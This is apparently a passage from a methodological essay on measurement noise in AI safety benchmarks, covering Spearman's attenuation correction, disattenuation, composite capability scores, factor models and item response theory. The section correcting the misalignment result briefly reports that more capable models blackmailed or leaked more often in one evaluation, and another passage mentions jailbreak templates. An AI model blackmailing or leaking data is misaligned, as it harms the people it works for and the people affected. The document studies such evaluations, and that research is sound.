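Scoring can go wrong even when the answers are readable. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it settles on an answer, and Gringras found that taking its last stated answer instead of an earlier one raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side experiment, a scoring program counted the pronoun "I" as a multiple-choice letter, which made the gap between two scaffolds 48 points instead of 15. The bug penalised long answers every time, so running the experiment again would have reproduced the error.

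## Correcting a correlation for noise

No statistical correction can remove an error that recurs every time, as that scoring bug did. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for errors that change from one repetition to the next. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* treats this correction as the starting point of test theory.

### Why independent errors shrink a correlation

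Suppose researchers test a panel of models on a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark, with observed scores S and C:

S = true safety score + safety error

C = true capability score + capability error

The covariance of S and C is then the sum of four covariances. One is between the two true scores, two are between a true score and the other benchmark's error, and one is between the two errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, every term but the covariance of the true scores is zero:

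covariance of S and C = covariance of the true scores

So noise leaves the covariance unchanged, but it increases the variance of each score. The Pearson correlation divides the covariance by the two standard deviations, and the extra variance makes the result smaller. Reliability is the true-score share of the observed variance, so the standard deviation of the true scores equals that of the observed scores times √reliability. Substituting this for both benchmarks gives Spearman's attenuation formula:

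observed r = true r × √(reliability of S × reliability of C)

With a true correlation of 0.90 and reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.95, the observed correlation is 0.90 × √0.76, or 0.78.

Udny Yule pointed out in *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* that collecting more observations does not close this gap. Testing 200 models instead of 20 gives a more precise estimate of the shrunken correlation. To bring the observed correlation closer to the true one, researchers have to measure each model more reliably, with more items, runs or graders.

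The formula also implies that a benchmark's observed correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the benchmark's reliability, because no true correlation exceeds 1. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains this limit in a framework for psychological research on language models. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.30 cannot correlate above 0.55 even with a perfect measure of the same property.

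### One raw correlation, opposite verdicts

Turning the formula round gives an estimate of the true correlation:

true r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of S × reliability of C)

This step is disattenuation. Its effect depends heavily on the reliabilities, as a raw capability correlation of 0.80 shows:

| Reliability of both scores | Corrected correlation | Share of true safety variance that true capability predicts |
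|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.82 | 68% |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 89% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 100% |

A raw correlation of 0.80 doesn't by itself show how much of the real variation in safety scores is unrelated to capability. The share is about a third if reliability is 0.97, but zero if reliability is 0.80, in which case the safety benchmark ranks models exactly as a capability benchmark would, apart from noise.

Low correlations are just as ambiguous. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. If a safety benchmark has a reliability of 0.30 and the capability score has a reliability of 0.97, correcting a raw correlation of 0.40 for noise gives 0.74, which is higher than the average raw correlation between two of their capability benchmarks.

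The same arithmetic shows that a rule rewarding low raw correlations with capability also rewards noise, because a designer can lower the correlation by cutting items. A benchmark with 210 items, a reliability of 0.90 and the same true correlation of 0.74 would have a raw correlation of 0.69. By the Spearman–Brown formula, cutting it to 10 items would lower its reliability to 0.30, and its raw correlation would fall to 0.40.

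Nobody has published the reliabilities needed to tell whether this happened to any of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. But we can use the formula to calculate how unreliable each benchmark would have to be for the verdict to change. The table assumes a capability reliability of 0.97. CrowS-Pairs tests language models for stereotypes common in the United States.

| Benchmark (chat models) | Raw correlation | Corrected value passes 0.40 if reliability is below | Capability predicts over half the true variance if reliability is below |
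|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.373 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.332 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Human jailbreaks | −0.314 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.285 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Ordinary noise could overturn the label "low", at least for BBQ and Discrim-Eval, since reliabilities of 0.7 to 0.9 are common. The claim that capability explains less than half of what these benchmarks measure is much safer, because only a very noisy benchmark would overturn it. Noise is even less likely to be masking a strong correlation in *PropensityBench*, which reports 0.10. The true value could be 0.70 only if the product of the two reliabilities were 0.02, though a product of 0.25 would be enough to make it 0.20.

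### How much of a safety score is its own

A corrected correlation describes only the true scores. Someone deciding whether a benchmark is worth running also needs to know how much of the variation in observed scores is neither noise nor explained by capability.

Set the variance of the observed safety scores to 1. The true-score part of it equals the reliability of S. Of that part, true capability predicts a fraction equal to the squared true correlation, which is r² ÷ (reliability of S × reliability of C). Multiplying the two gives

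variance predictable from true capability = r² ÷ reliability of C

The reliability of S has cancelled out. Subtracting this amount from the true-score variance leaves

unique reliable variance = reliability of S − r² ÷ reliability of C

For the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues report a capability correlation of 0.812. Its square is 0.66, and dividing by a capability reliability of 0.97 gives 0.68. The rest depends on TruthfulQA's own reliability:

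| Assumed reliability of TruthfulQA | Corrected correlation | Predictable from true capability | Unique reliable variance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 68% | 27% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 0.89 | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 68% | 7% | 25% |

All the reliabilities here are illustrative. The capability reliability of 0.97 matches what Wang and colleagues found for GPQA among later models, and Ren and colleagues' capability score pools 12 benchmarks. A lower capability reliability would leave less unique variance. At 0.85, the 27% in the top row falls to 17%.

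TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of a model's score is at most 1.75 percentage points. Sampling error would then lower the reliability to 0.75 only if the standard deviation of scores across models were as small as 3.5 points. If it were 8 points, the reliability would be 0.95. The chat models in the study range from half a billion parameters to many billions, so their scores are likely to vary widely, and 0.95 is the more plausible reliability for a rerun with similar questions.

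It may be too high for claims about truthfulness across settings, because the effect of scaffolds on TruthfulQA scores varied widely between models in Gringras's experiment. Counting these differences as error lowers the reliability, and most of the reduction comes out of the unique variance. The unique variance that remains may not reflect truthfulness either, since it would also include differences in how models handle multiple-choice questions.

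### Correcting the misalignment result

Wang and colleagues published both a correlation and reliabilities, so their data allow a correction with fewer assumptions. Across 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour on the misalignment test, meaning that more capable models blackmailed or leaked more often. The two reliability estimates for that test were 0.98, for a rerun of the same decisions, and 0.70, for agreement between the blackmail and leaking scenarios. With a capability reliability of 0.97, the corrected values are:

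−0.44 ÷ √(0.97 × 0.98) = −0.45

−0.44 ÷ √(0.97 × 0.70) = −0.53

Noise hardly matters for a claim about these two scenarios, but for a claim about harmful behaviour more generally, capability would predict 28% of the true variance instead of 19%. Neither correction changes the direction of the result or makes the relationship strong.

The choice between them depends on which errors the claim is meant to be free of. *Optimal methods for disattenuating correlation coefficients under realistic measurement conditions* (Morris, 2020) compared 14 ways of correcting correlations between questionnaires in simulated data. The most accurate used two testing occasions and allowed for all the main sources of error, including errors that two questionnaires share on the same day. Corrections based on a single occasion or on simple retests were less accurate. Retesting a language model with fixed prompts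 misses even more error than retesting a person, so a correction based on such a retest is likely to be too small.

The interval around the reliability of 0.70 is wide, from 0.27 to 0.88. The corrected correlation would be −0.86 at the low end and −0.48 at the high end. When Wang and colleagues expanded the panel to 40 models, the raw correlation shrank to −0.16. Correcting for the same reliabilities gives −0.19, so the choice of models changed the result far more than the correction did.

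Correction barely changes the correlations for the audit's other safety benchmarks. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent is 0.30 across 21 models, and it is still 0.30 after correction using their split-half reliabilities.

### How uncertain a corrected correlation is

With a few dozen models, even the raw correlation is imprecise. The standard way to find its 95% interval is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert both ends back to correlations. For TruthfulQA, r is 0.812 and n is 26, so z is 1.13 ± 0.41 and the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.91. This method treats the 26 models as independent, although several are different sizes or versions of the same model, and the interval it gives is slightly too narrow for a rank correlation.

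The correction widens the interval because it divides both ends by the same number as the estimate. If TruthfulQA's reliability is 0.95, the corrected interval is 0.65 to 0.95. If it is 0.75, the interval is 0.73 to 1.07, which extends above the maximum possible correlation of 1. The unique reliable variance is even less certain, ranging from 9% to 55% in the 0.95 case and from below zero to 35% in the 0.75 case. These ranges overlap so much that a sample of 26 models is too small to determine whether TruthfulQA adds anything to a capability score, even if its reliability were known.

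Researchers also have to estimate the reliability, which adds more uncertainty. *Correction for attenuation*, a statistics blog post, mentions the complication that the correlation and the two reliabilities may come from samples of different sizes. The misalignment correction above, for example, combines a correlation from 21 models with capability reliabilities from about 45.

If the item-level results are available for one panel, a bootstrap can handle all of this together:

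1. Draw a new panel of the same size from the original models, with replacement, and keep each model's item results on both benchmarks.
2. Compute the correlation and both reliabilities in the new panel, then the corrected correlation.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the corrected values.

The correlation and the reliabilities need to come from the same resampled panel because they tend to move together. A resample that omits the weakest models has less true variation, which lowers the correlation and both reliabilities, and the correction's division cancels some of the change. Rönkkö and Cho recommend the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, which adjusts the ends of the range for skew.

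Their simulations show how much the choice of reliability coefficient matters. The simulated scales had three items of very unequal quality, and the true correlation was 0.70. Cronbach's alpha understates reliability for such scales, so the correction overshoots. The 95% intervals based on alpha contained the true correlation 85% of the time with 50 cases, but only 61% of the time with 1,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value. With a coefficient that allows for unequal items, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Benchmarks have many more than three items, which reduces this problem, but a larger panel won't fix a biased reliability estimate.

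### When the correction exceeds 1

A correction for grader noise can easily go wrong when the reliability is borrowed from another study. MT-Bench has a raw capability correlation of 0.787, and Anand's ceiling on its reliability, with one grader and a generic scale, was 0.600. Using these figures, the corrected correlation is 0.787 ÷ √(0.600 × 0.97), or 1.03. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the reliability of 0.600 evidently doesn't fit Ren and colleagues' setting, which had different models and a different grader. With the ceiling of 0.798 that Anand found for the benchmark's own instructions, the corrected correlation is 0.89.

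A corrected correlation can exceed 1 because of shared errors or by chance. In Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, where the errors were random by design, about half of the corrected estimates exceeded 1 when the true correlation was exactly 1. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* (Schumacker, 1996) takes values above 1 as a sign that the errors are not random and advises researchers to report them as 1.0. Cutting such values back to 1 is common, and *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does so when comparing correlations in models' answers with those in people's. But readers who see only "1.0" cannot tell whether the formula gave 1.01 or 3.

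Much larger values are possible when reliability is low. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how difficult each training image is for a neural network, within each of the 100 classes of an image dataset. Each class had about 500 images, and both measures came from two training runs. The textbook correction gave correlations beyond ±1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and some were negative. A negative estimate occurs when repeated measurements of the same image differ more than one would expect by chance, given how much the images differ from each other.

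Li and Ni also prove that, under mild conditions, the correction's expected squared error is infinite, because the estimated reliability can always fall just above zero, and dividing by such a small number produces an enormous error. Using separate runs for the correlation and the reliabilities does not prevent this. The chance of it happening shrinks very quickly as the sample or the true reliability grows, so the proof matters mainly for small, noisy studies.

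They propose a more cautious rule. Researchers first test whether each reliability is clearly above zero, and report the raw correlation if either fails. Otherwise, they correct using the upper confidence limits of the reliabilities instead of the estimates, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.4, reliabilities of 0.2 and only 20 units, the rule left the correlation uncorrected 94% of the time. With 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

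Most panels in the safety literature have closer to 20 models than 500. For benchmarks such as MMLU or R-Judge, whose reliabilities are well above 0.9, the ordinary correction is stable but makes almost no difference. For a very noisy benchmark, it could make a large difference, but a panel of 20 is too small to make it stable. The misalignment test falls between these cases. If its 0.70 is treated as the kind of estimate Li and Ni use, the upper limit would be about 0.83, and their rule would give a correlation of about −0.49 instead of −0.53.

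### Rank correlations

Spearman derived the formula for ordinary correlations between scores. It is only approximate for rank correlations, which Ren and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Desai and colleagues report. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this when it applies the formula to ranks. The derivation fails for ranks because errors in ranks depend on the true ranks. Noise can only move the best model in a panel down and the worst model up. Models with nearly equal scores also swap places easily, while a model whose score is far from the others keeps its rank despite the same amount of noise.

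If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, we can check how much it matters that the correction formula is applied directly to a rank correlation. To do this, we convert the rank correlation to a Pearson correlation using r = 2 sin(π × rank correlation ÷ 6), correct that, and convert back. For TruthfulQA with a reliability of 0.95, this gives 0.848, compared with 0.846 from applying the formula directly. With a reliability of 0.75, it gives 0.964, compared with 0.952. Both differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty from having 26 models, but they could be larger if many models are bunched at the top of the scale.

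### Whether to correct routinely

Psychologists have disagreed about how freely to use the correction. Schmidt and Hunter (1996), in *Measurement Error in Psychological Research*, argue that removing the bias that measurement error causes becomes more important as a field turns to developing and testing theories. They regard both improper correction and failure to correct as problems. Schmidt later wrote that the data psychologists base their conclusions on are often deceptive. According to *The Lie Detector*, a profile of Schmidt by the Association for Psychological Science, his work on correction led to "surprising findings" about constructs that researchers had thought distinct.

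Correcting for noise has already changed a conclusion about language models. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) compared the correlations between psychological scales in models' answers with the same correlations in people's answers. The models seemed to exaggerate the human pattern. After the researchers corrected the human correlations for unreliability, the ratio between the model and human correlations was about 1 for every model, so noise in the human data could explain the apparent exaggeration. But *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, which makes a similar comparison, warns that underestimating the reliabilities inflates the corrected human correlations and makes the models' exaggeration look smaller than it is.

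Paul Muchinsky was more wary. According to Schumacker's summary, he accepted that correction can show whether a correlation is low because of noise or because two measures are really unrelated. But he cautioned that correction does not improve the measures or their predictive power and cannot replace precise measurement. He added that corrected correlations are unsuited to hypothesis tests and not directly comparable with uncorrected ones.

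Correcting a correlation does not improve the scores developers use to choose models. Even with a corrected correlation of 0.95, a noisy safety score would be no better at picking out the safer of two models. Corrected correlations are also not comparable with raw ones, which affects the yardsticks in *Safetywashing*. It would be unfair to compare TruthfulQA's corrected 0.85 with the raw 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT. If each section had a reliability of 0.90, again an illustrative figure, their corrected correlation would be 0.91, and TruthfulQA would be less closely correlated with capability than the two sections are with each other.

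Two raw correlations may not be comparable if the benchmarks differ in reliability. Noise alone could have produced the gap of 0.15 that Desai and colleagues found between BBQ's correlations with reasoning tests and with other bias tests. If BBQ had a true correlation of 0.70 with both kinds of test, and the reliabilities were 0.95 for BBQ, 0.97 for the reasoning tests and about 0.59 for the other bias tests, the raw gap would be 0.15. Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label generally agree less with one another than capability benchmarks do. Noisier safety scores would also contribute to that difference.

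Muchinsky's objection to hypothesis tests is weaker now that bootstrap intervals are easy to compute. On the whole, the case for correcting is strong when the question is what a benchmark measures, as long as researchers report the raw correlation, the reliabilities and an interval with the corrected value.

### Cut-offs for corrected correlations

Correcting a correlation doesn't settle how high it has to be before two measures count as the same. Rönkkö and Cho describe how critics called grit redundant when it correlated with conscientiousness at 0.66 (0.84 after correction), while researchers accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at 0.72 (0.83 after correction). Across the studies they reviewed, nearly everyone saw a problem above 0.9, and few saw one below 0.8.

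They therefore propose four categories based on the upper end of the 95% interval around the corrected correlation. For a negative correlation, they use the absolute value of the lower end.

| End of the interval | Category |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No problem |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Marginal problem |
| 0.9 to 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or above | Severe problem |

Rönkkö and Cho present these as adjustable guidelines. "No problem" means only that the data contain no evidence of a problem. They prefer to estimate the correlation with a latent-variable model, but in their simulations the correction formula gave nearly the same average values with a suitable reliability coefficient.

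These calculations treat the reliabilities as known. For TruthfulQA, the upper end of the corrected interval is 0.95 if the benchmark's reliability is 0.95, which is a moderate problem, and 1.07 if its reliability is 0.75, which is a severe one. For the misalignment test, the raw interval around the correlation of −0.44 extends to −0.73. The corrected interval extends to −0.75 if the test's reliability is 0.98, which is no problem, and to −0.89 if its reliability is 0.70, which is a marginal one.

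This approach treats noise very differently from a 40% cutoff on raw correlations. If the panel had 26 models, the benchmark with a reliability of 0.30 and a raw correlation of 0.40 would have a corrected interval extending to 1.26. It would fall into the severe category because the data would be consistent with it measuring only capability. Designers would have to make the benchmark more reliable to show that it is distinct. The drawback is that benchmarks tested on small panels fail almost automatically. With 26 models, any raw correlation above 0.60 has an interval that reaches 0.8 before correction, however reliable the scores are.

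Rönkkö and Cho also warn against relying on the number alone. They imagine two thermometers, one that registers only temperatures above freezing and one that registers only those below. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45, even if neither thermometer is noisy. Safety benchmarks can have similar limits. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could not distinguish between the models in the safer half of the panel. Disattenuation would not have helped, because those models would get the same perfect score on every rerun. Averaging over three templates left no model with a perfect score.

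## Capability as a composite or a latent variable

Ren and colleagues pooled 12 benchmarks into their capability score, whereas the corrections so far have treated it as a single test with a reliability of 0.97. Pooling averages out much of what is specific to each benchmark, so a benchmark correlates more strongly with the pooled score than with the single benchmarks inside it. This undermines one of their reference values, the average correlation between single benchmarks, because they compare it with correlations that involve the pooled score.

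### The thirteenth benchmark

We can work out what correlation an ordinary capability benchmark would have with the pooled score. Suppose, as a simplification, that every pair of the 12 benchmarks has the same correlation, equal to the average of 0.675 for chat models. If each benchmark has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum consists of 12 variances and 132 covariances:

variance of the sum = 12 + 132 × 0.675 = 101.1

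When all the correlations are equal, the first principal component gives every benchmark the same weight, so it is this sum on a different scale. Its share of the total variance is (1 + 11 × 0.675) ÷ 12, or 70.2%. Ren and colleagues report 70.8%, so the simplification fits well on this point.

Now add a thirteenth capability benchmark that also correlates at 0.675 with each of the others. Its covariance with the sum is 12 × 0.675, or 8.1, and the standard deviation of the sum is √101.1, or 10.05:

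correlation with the composite = 8.1 ÷ 10.05 = 0.81

The new benchmark correlates no more strongly with the 12 benchmarks than they do with one another. Its correlation rises from 0.675 with a single benchmark to 0.81 with the composite only because the composite is less noisy than its parts. The table gives the same calculation for composites of other sizes.

| Benchmarks in the composite | Reliability of the composite | Expected correlation with one more benchmark |
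|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.82 |

The reliabilities come from the Spearman–Brown formula, with whole benchmarks in place of half-tests. They estimate how strongly the composite would correlate with a second composite made from the same number of different benchmarks.

The fair comparison for a correlation with this capability score is therefore about 0.81. ETHICS (0.822) and TruthfulQA (0.812) match it almost exactly. Comparing them with 0.675 would make them seem more closely tied to capability than capability benchmarks are to one another, but that difference is an artefact of the comparison.

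Under the same assumption, we can also convert a correlation with the composite into the average correlation with the single capability benchmarks by multiplying it by 10.05 ÷ 12. This gives about 0.69 for ETHICS and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. These are the figures to compare with 0.675, or with the 0.815 correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, which are also single tests. After the conversion, TruthfulQA's correlation is no longer close to the one between the college entrance exams.

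GPQA and QuALITY provide a rough check, since neither is among the 12 and both test knowledge or comprehension. Their correlations with the capability score are 0.777 and 0.888 respectively, one below 0.81 and one above.

Real capability benchmarks don't all correlate equally with one another. The correlations among the 12 have a standard deviation of 0.143, and MATH and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, correlate somewhat less with the others. Each of the 12 is also part of the composite, which inflates its correlation with the composite. Removing that contribution, assuming equal weights, lowers MedQA's correlation from 0.897 to about 0.87 and MATH's from 0.615 to about 0.55. A capability benchmark's correlation with the composite can therefore be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.87, a range that includes MT-Bench (0.787) and Chatbot Arena (0.621). A safety benchmark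 whose correlation is below 0.81 may still measure only capability, as MATH does.

Among base models, the first component accounts for 78.3% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of 0.76 between benchmarks and changes the yardstick to 0.86. GPQA (0.804) and QuALITY (0.905) are again on either side of it, but ETHICS (0.703) and TruthfulQA (0.697) fall well short. With 27 base models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.70 reaches only 0.85, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Noisier safety scores among base models might explain part of it. Still, the finding that ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like typical capability tests holds for chat models but is doubtful for base models.

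### What counts as error in TruthfulQA

The composite's reliability of 0.96 looks much like the 0.97 used earlier, but it rests on a broader definition of error. The earlier figure counts only the choice of questions within a benchmark as error. The new one also counts everything that a benchmark does not share with the others, including any special skill it tests. For a single benchmark the two definitions give very different reliabilities, and they lead to opposite conclusions about TruthfulQA:

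| What counts as error | Reliability of TruthfulQA | Reliability of the capability score | Corrected correlation | Unique reliable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of questions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 27% |
| Everything peculiar to one benchmark | 0.675 | 0.96 | 1.01 | −1% |

The top row repeats the illustrative reliabilities from the previous section, but pooling 12 benchmarks would raise the capability score's reliability under this definition to about 0.99. That would lower the corrected correlation slightly, to 0.84.

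The value of 0.85 is the relevant one for deciding whether to run TruthfulQA alongside a set of capability benchmarks. Even with unlimited similar questions, TruthfulQA would rank models somewhat differently from the capability score. About a quarter of the variance in its scores reflects stable differences that the capability score does not capture.

The value of 1.01 is relevant to whether TruthfulQA stands apart from capability benchmarks as a group. TruthfulQA does not, because it shares as much with them as they typically share with one another.

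The two rows differ only in how they treat that 27% of the variance, which would appear again with new questions of the same kind but is not shared with other benchmarks. It might reflect truthfulness or skill at answering TruthfulQA's style of question. Counting all of it as error is harsh, since a large share of the variance in MATH scores is also not shared with the other benchmarks, and most people would call that mathematical skill.

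The reliability of 0.675 also comes from capability benchmarks. It measures how well they agree with one another, whereas a claim about truthfulness calls for TruthfulQA's agreement with other tests of truthfulness. If that agreement were 0.85, the corrected correlation would be 0.90. Some evidence suggests that it may be lower. Ren and colleagues also had chat models write answers to TruthfulQA's questions, which GPT-4o then graded. The truthfulness of those answers correlated with capability at only 0.328, compared with 0.812 for the multiple-choice version. The correlation was 0.729 when answers also had to be informative, so that "I have no comment" received no credit. The same questions can therefore correlate strongly or weakly with capability, depending on how answers are scored.

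### Components and factors

Principal component analysis has no term for error, so any noise or peculiarity in the benchmarks goes into the capability score along with what they share. A factor model separates the two. In its simplest form, with standardised scores, it describes each model's score on benchmark j as

score on benchmark j = λⱼ × g + eⱼ

Here g is the model's value on a latent variable, called a factor, that affects all the benchmarks. The loading λⱼ is how strongly benchmark j depends on g, and eⱼ is the part of the score that the other benchmarks do not share. If the e terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

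When 12 benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.675, each has a loading of √0.675, or 0.82, on the common factor. The factor then accounts for 67.5% of the variance, and the first principal component accounts for 70.2%. The 2.7-point difference is unshared variance that the component includes. It is small because there are many benchmarks and they correlate strongly. With three benchmarks that correlate at 0.30, the component would account for 53% of the variance and the factor for 30%.

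The factor model does not separate the part of eⱼ that is noise from the part that is a stable skill only one benchmark tests. Separating them takes repeated measurements, such as split halves. Fitting a factor to whole benchmarks therefore treats both parts as error, which is the broader definition. On that definition, TruthfulQA would have a loading of about 0.83 on the capability factor, compared with 0.82 for a typical capability benchmark.

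Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compares principal component analysis with factor analysis, using the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Kearns shows that principal component analysis amounts to a factor model with all the error terms set to zero. If a benchmark has an odd answer format that lowers some models' scores, a factor model can assign the effect to that benchmark's error term, whereas principal component analysis has to include it in the estimates of capability.

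This should make factors better at predicting scores on new tests. Kearns withheld each subtask in turn and predicted the best 20% of its scores from the capabilities each method estimated from the other 18. The factor-based method, which also used model size, had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for principal components. It was more accurate on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and one subtask accounted for about 70% of it.

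### How much of the general factor is model size

Kearns is mainly concerned that the general factor may only be a stand-in for model size. A factor analysis of the 19 subtasks produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and larger models scored higher on it. To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve relating each subtask's scores to the logarithm of the number of parameters, then correlated the residuals. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

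Model size clearly contributes to the correlations, but they keep most of their strength once size is accounted for. Size also predicts less than half (47%) of the variance in scores on the dominant factor. Parameter counts are an incomplete measure of scale, though, because they omit the amount of training data.

Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor illusory. The evidence is a "structured capabilities model" in which size affects several latent capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. No factor dominates in this model, and the three largest hold 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. However, the model also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits at 0 and 100%. When Kearns applied the same rescaling without the size term, the three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling apparently broke up the dominant factor. The dominance of a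 first component or factor can therefore depend on the scale of the scores.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead of parameter counts, which developers of the newest models mostly don't publish. It covers 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work, from a leaderboard of frontier models. Across the 96 model configurations with complete scores, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. By the calculation above, a typical thirteenth benchmark would correlate at 0.88 with a composite of these 12, so a correlation of 0.81 would be lower than normal for this set.

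The standard tests for the number of factors retained only one, and the four professional benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. With linear methods, however, three factors predicted scores on a withheld professional benchmark better than one did. They reduced squared error on standardised scores by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), just under 4% of the variance. With decision-tree methods, one factor predicted better than three. The linear result suggests that benchmarks can carry some distinct information even when a factor analysis finds only one factor, though the amount here was small.

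### Testing for a correlation of 1

A factor model can test directly whether safety and capability are the same latent variable. The researcher gives several safety benchmarks one factor and several capability benchmarks another, with a correlation φ between the two factors. The model then implies that

correlation of a safety and a capability benchmark = λ(safety) × φ × λ(capability)

The test compares two versions of this model. The researcher estimates φ from the data in one version and fixes it at 1 in the other, which merges the two factors into one. The restricted version is a special case of the free one (the two are "nested"), so it can never fit better, and the test checks whether it fits much worse. The usual measure is twice the difference between the two versions' log-likelihoods, which compares how probable each version makes the data. If φ is the only parameter that differs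 and the result exceeds 3.84, the researcher rejects a correlation of 1 at the 5% level.

Suppose all the loadings are 0.82, so that benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.675. If φ is 1, safety benchmarks also correlate with capability benchmarks at 0.675. If φ is 0.8, those correlations drop to 0.54. The test checks for that drop. This is another form of disattenuation, because dividing 0.54 by 0.675 gives 0.8, but the model estimates the reliabilities and the correlation together.

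The researcher must still choose what counts as error. A safety factor estimated from two halves of TruthfulQA includes whatever is specific to TruthfulQA, and φ then corresponds to the corrected value of 0.85. If the factor is estimated from several different truthfulness benchmarks, it includes only what they share. The test cannot be run with a single undivided safety score unless the researcher has an estimate of that score's reliability from another source.

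Hardy and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in a study of more than 4,000 models, but among six capability benchmarks rather than between safety and capability. They fitted one statistical model with a single general factor and another with a separate but correlated factor for each benchmark. The correlated-factors model fitted slightly better, with an error of approximation of 0.05 against 0.06, where 0 is a perfect fit. But the general-factor model was better at predicting which answers withheld from the fitting were right. Its accuracy was 0.90, against 0.73 for the correlated-factors model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with both a general factor and uncorrelated benchmark-specific factors reached 0.95. A flexible model can fit better just because it adapts to accidents in the data, so a nested test is more convincing when the better-fitting model also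 predicts new responses better.

They also found that related items remained correlated under every structure they tried, which breaks the assumption that the error terms are independent.

### How many models the test needs

Most model panels in this field are too small for the nested test to distinguish a correlation of 1 from one slightly below it. The table gives the approximate number of independent models needed to reject a correlation of 1 with 80% probability, given three benchmarks of each kind, all with loadings of 0.82. The numbers come from the standard large-sample formula, which is rough for the smallest panels.

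| True correlation between safety and capability | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 77 |
| 0.95 | about 250 |

With 26 models and a true correlation of 0.90, the test would reject a correlation of 1 only about one time in three. Failing to reject it on such a panel is therefore very weak evidence that safety and capability are the same thing.

The models also have to be independent. The 26 chat models in "Safetywashing" come from nine families, and eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5. Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, which makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the results towards the largest families. Including more sizes or copies of the same models adds little evidence.

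Testing only a few models can make a set of benchmarks look more unified than it is. If 12 benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain 8.3% of the variance across an unlimited number of models. Across 26 models, it would typically explain about a fifth, because it also captures chance correlations. Horn's parallel analysis, a common way to choose the number of factors, guards against this by comparing the observed components with those from random data of the same size. The 70.8% for chat models is far above what chance would produce, so there is no doubt that a strong general component exists, but the smaller components are much harder to distinguish from noise.

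Kearns describes an earlier factor analysis of just 29 models. It found three factors, but scored 0.70 on a fit index where social scientists usually want at least 0.90.

### Item response theory

The methods above begin with each model's total score on a benchmark. Item response theory begins with its response to each item. The two-parameter version gives the probability that a model passes an item as

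P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The latent variable *θ* is the model's ability, which on a safety benchmark means its tendency to give responses that count as passing. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model passes the item half the time. The discrimination *a* is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. A model whose ability is 1 unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of passing if the discrimination is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2.

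Item response theory treats measurement error differently from test theory's single reliability for a whole panel. An item provides this much information about a model's ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information from the items. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information about a model that passes it half the time. If the model's ability is 2 units above the item's difficulty, it passes 98% of the time and the item provides only 0.07 units. With 25 such items, the standard error would be 0.2 for the model that passes half the time and 0.75 for the one that passes 98% of the time. A safety benchmark can therefore measure average models precisely and still be nearly useless for comparing the safest ones. A single reliability figure for the whole panel of models does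 not show this difference.

The parameters are hard to estimate from small panels of models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, divided their models into two groups, chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one group and checked them in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination, so most of the estimate was due to chance. After the researchers added priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values, the items kept 68%.

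### Eight safety benchmarks

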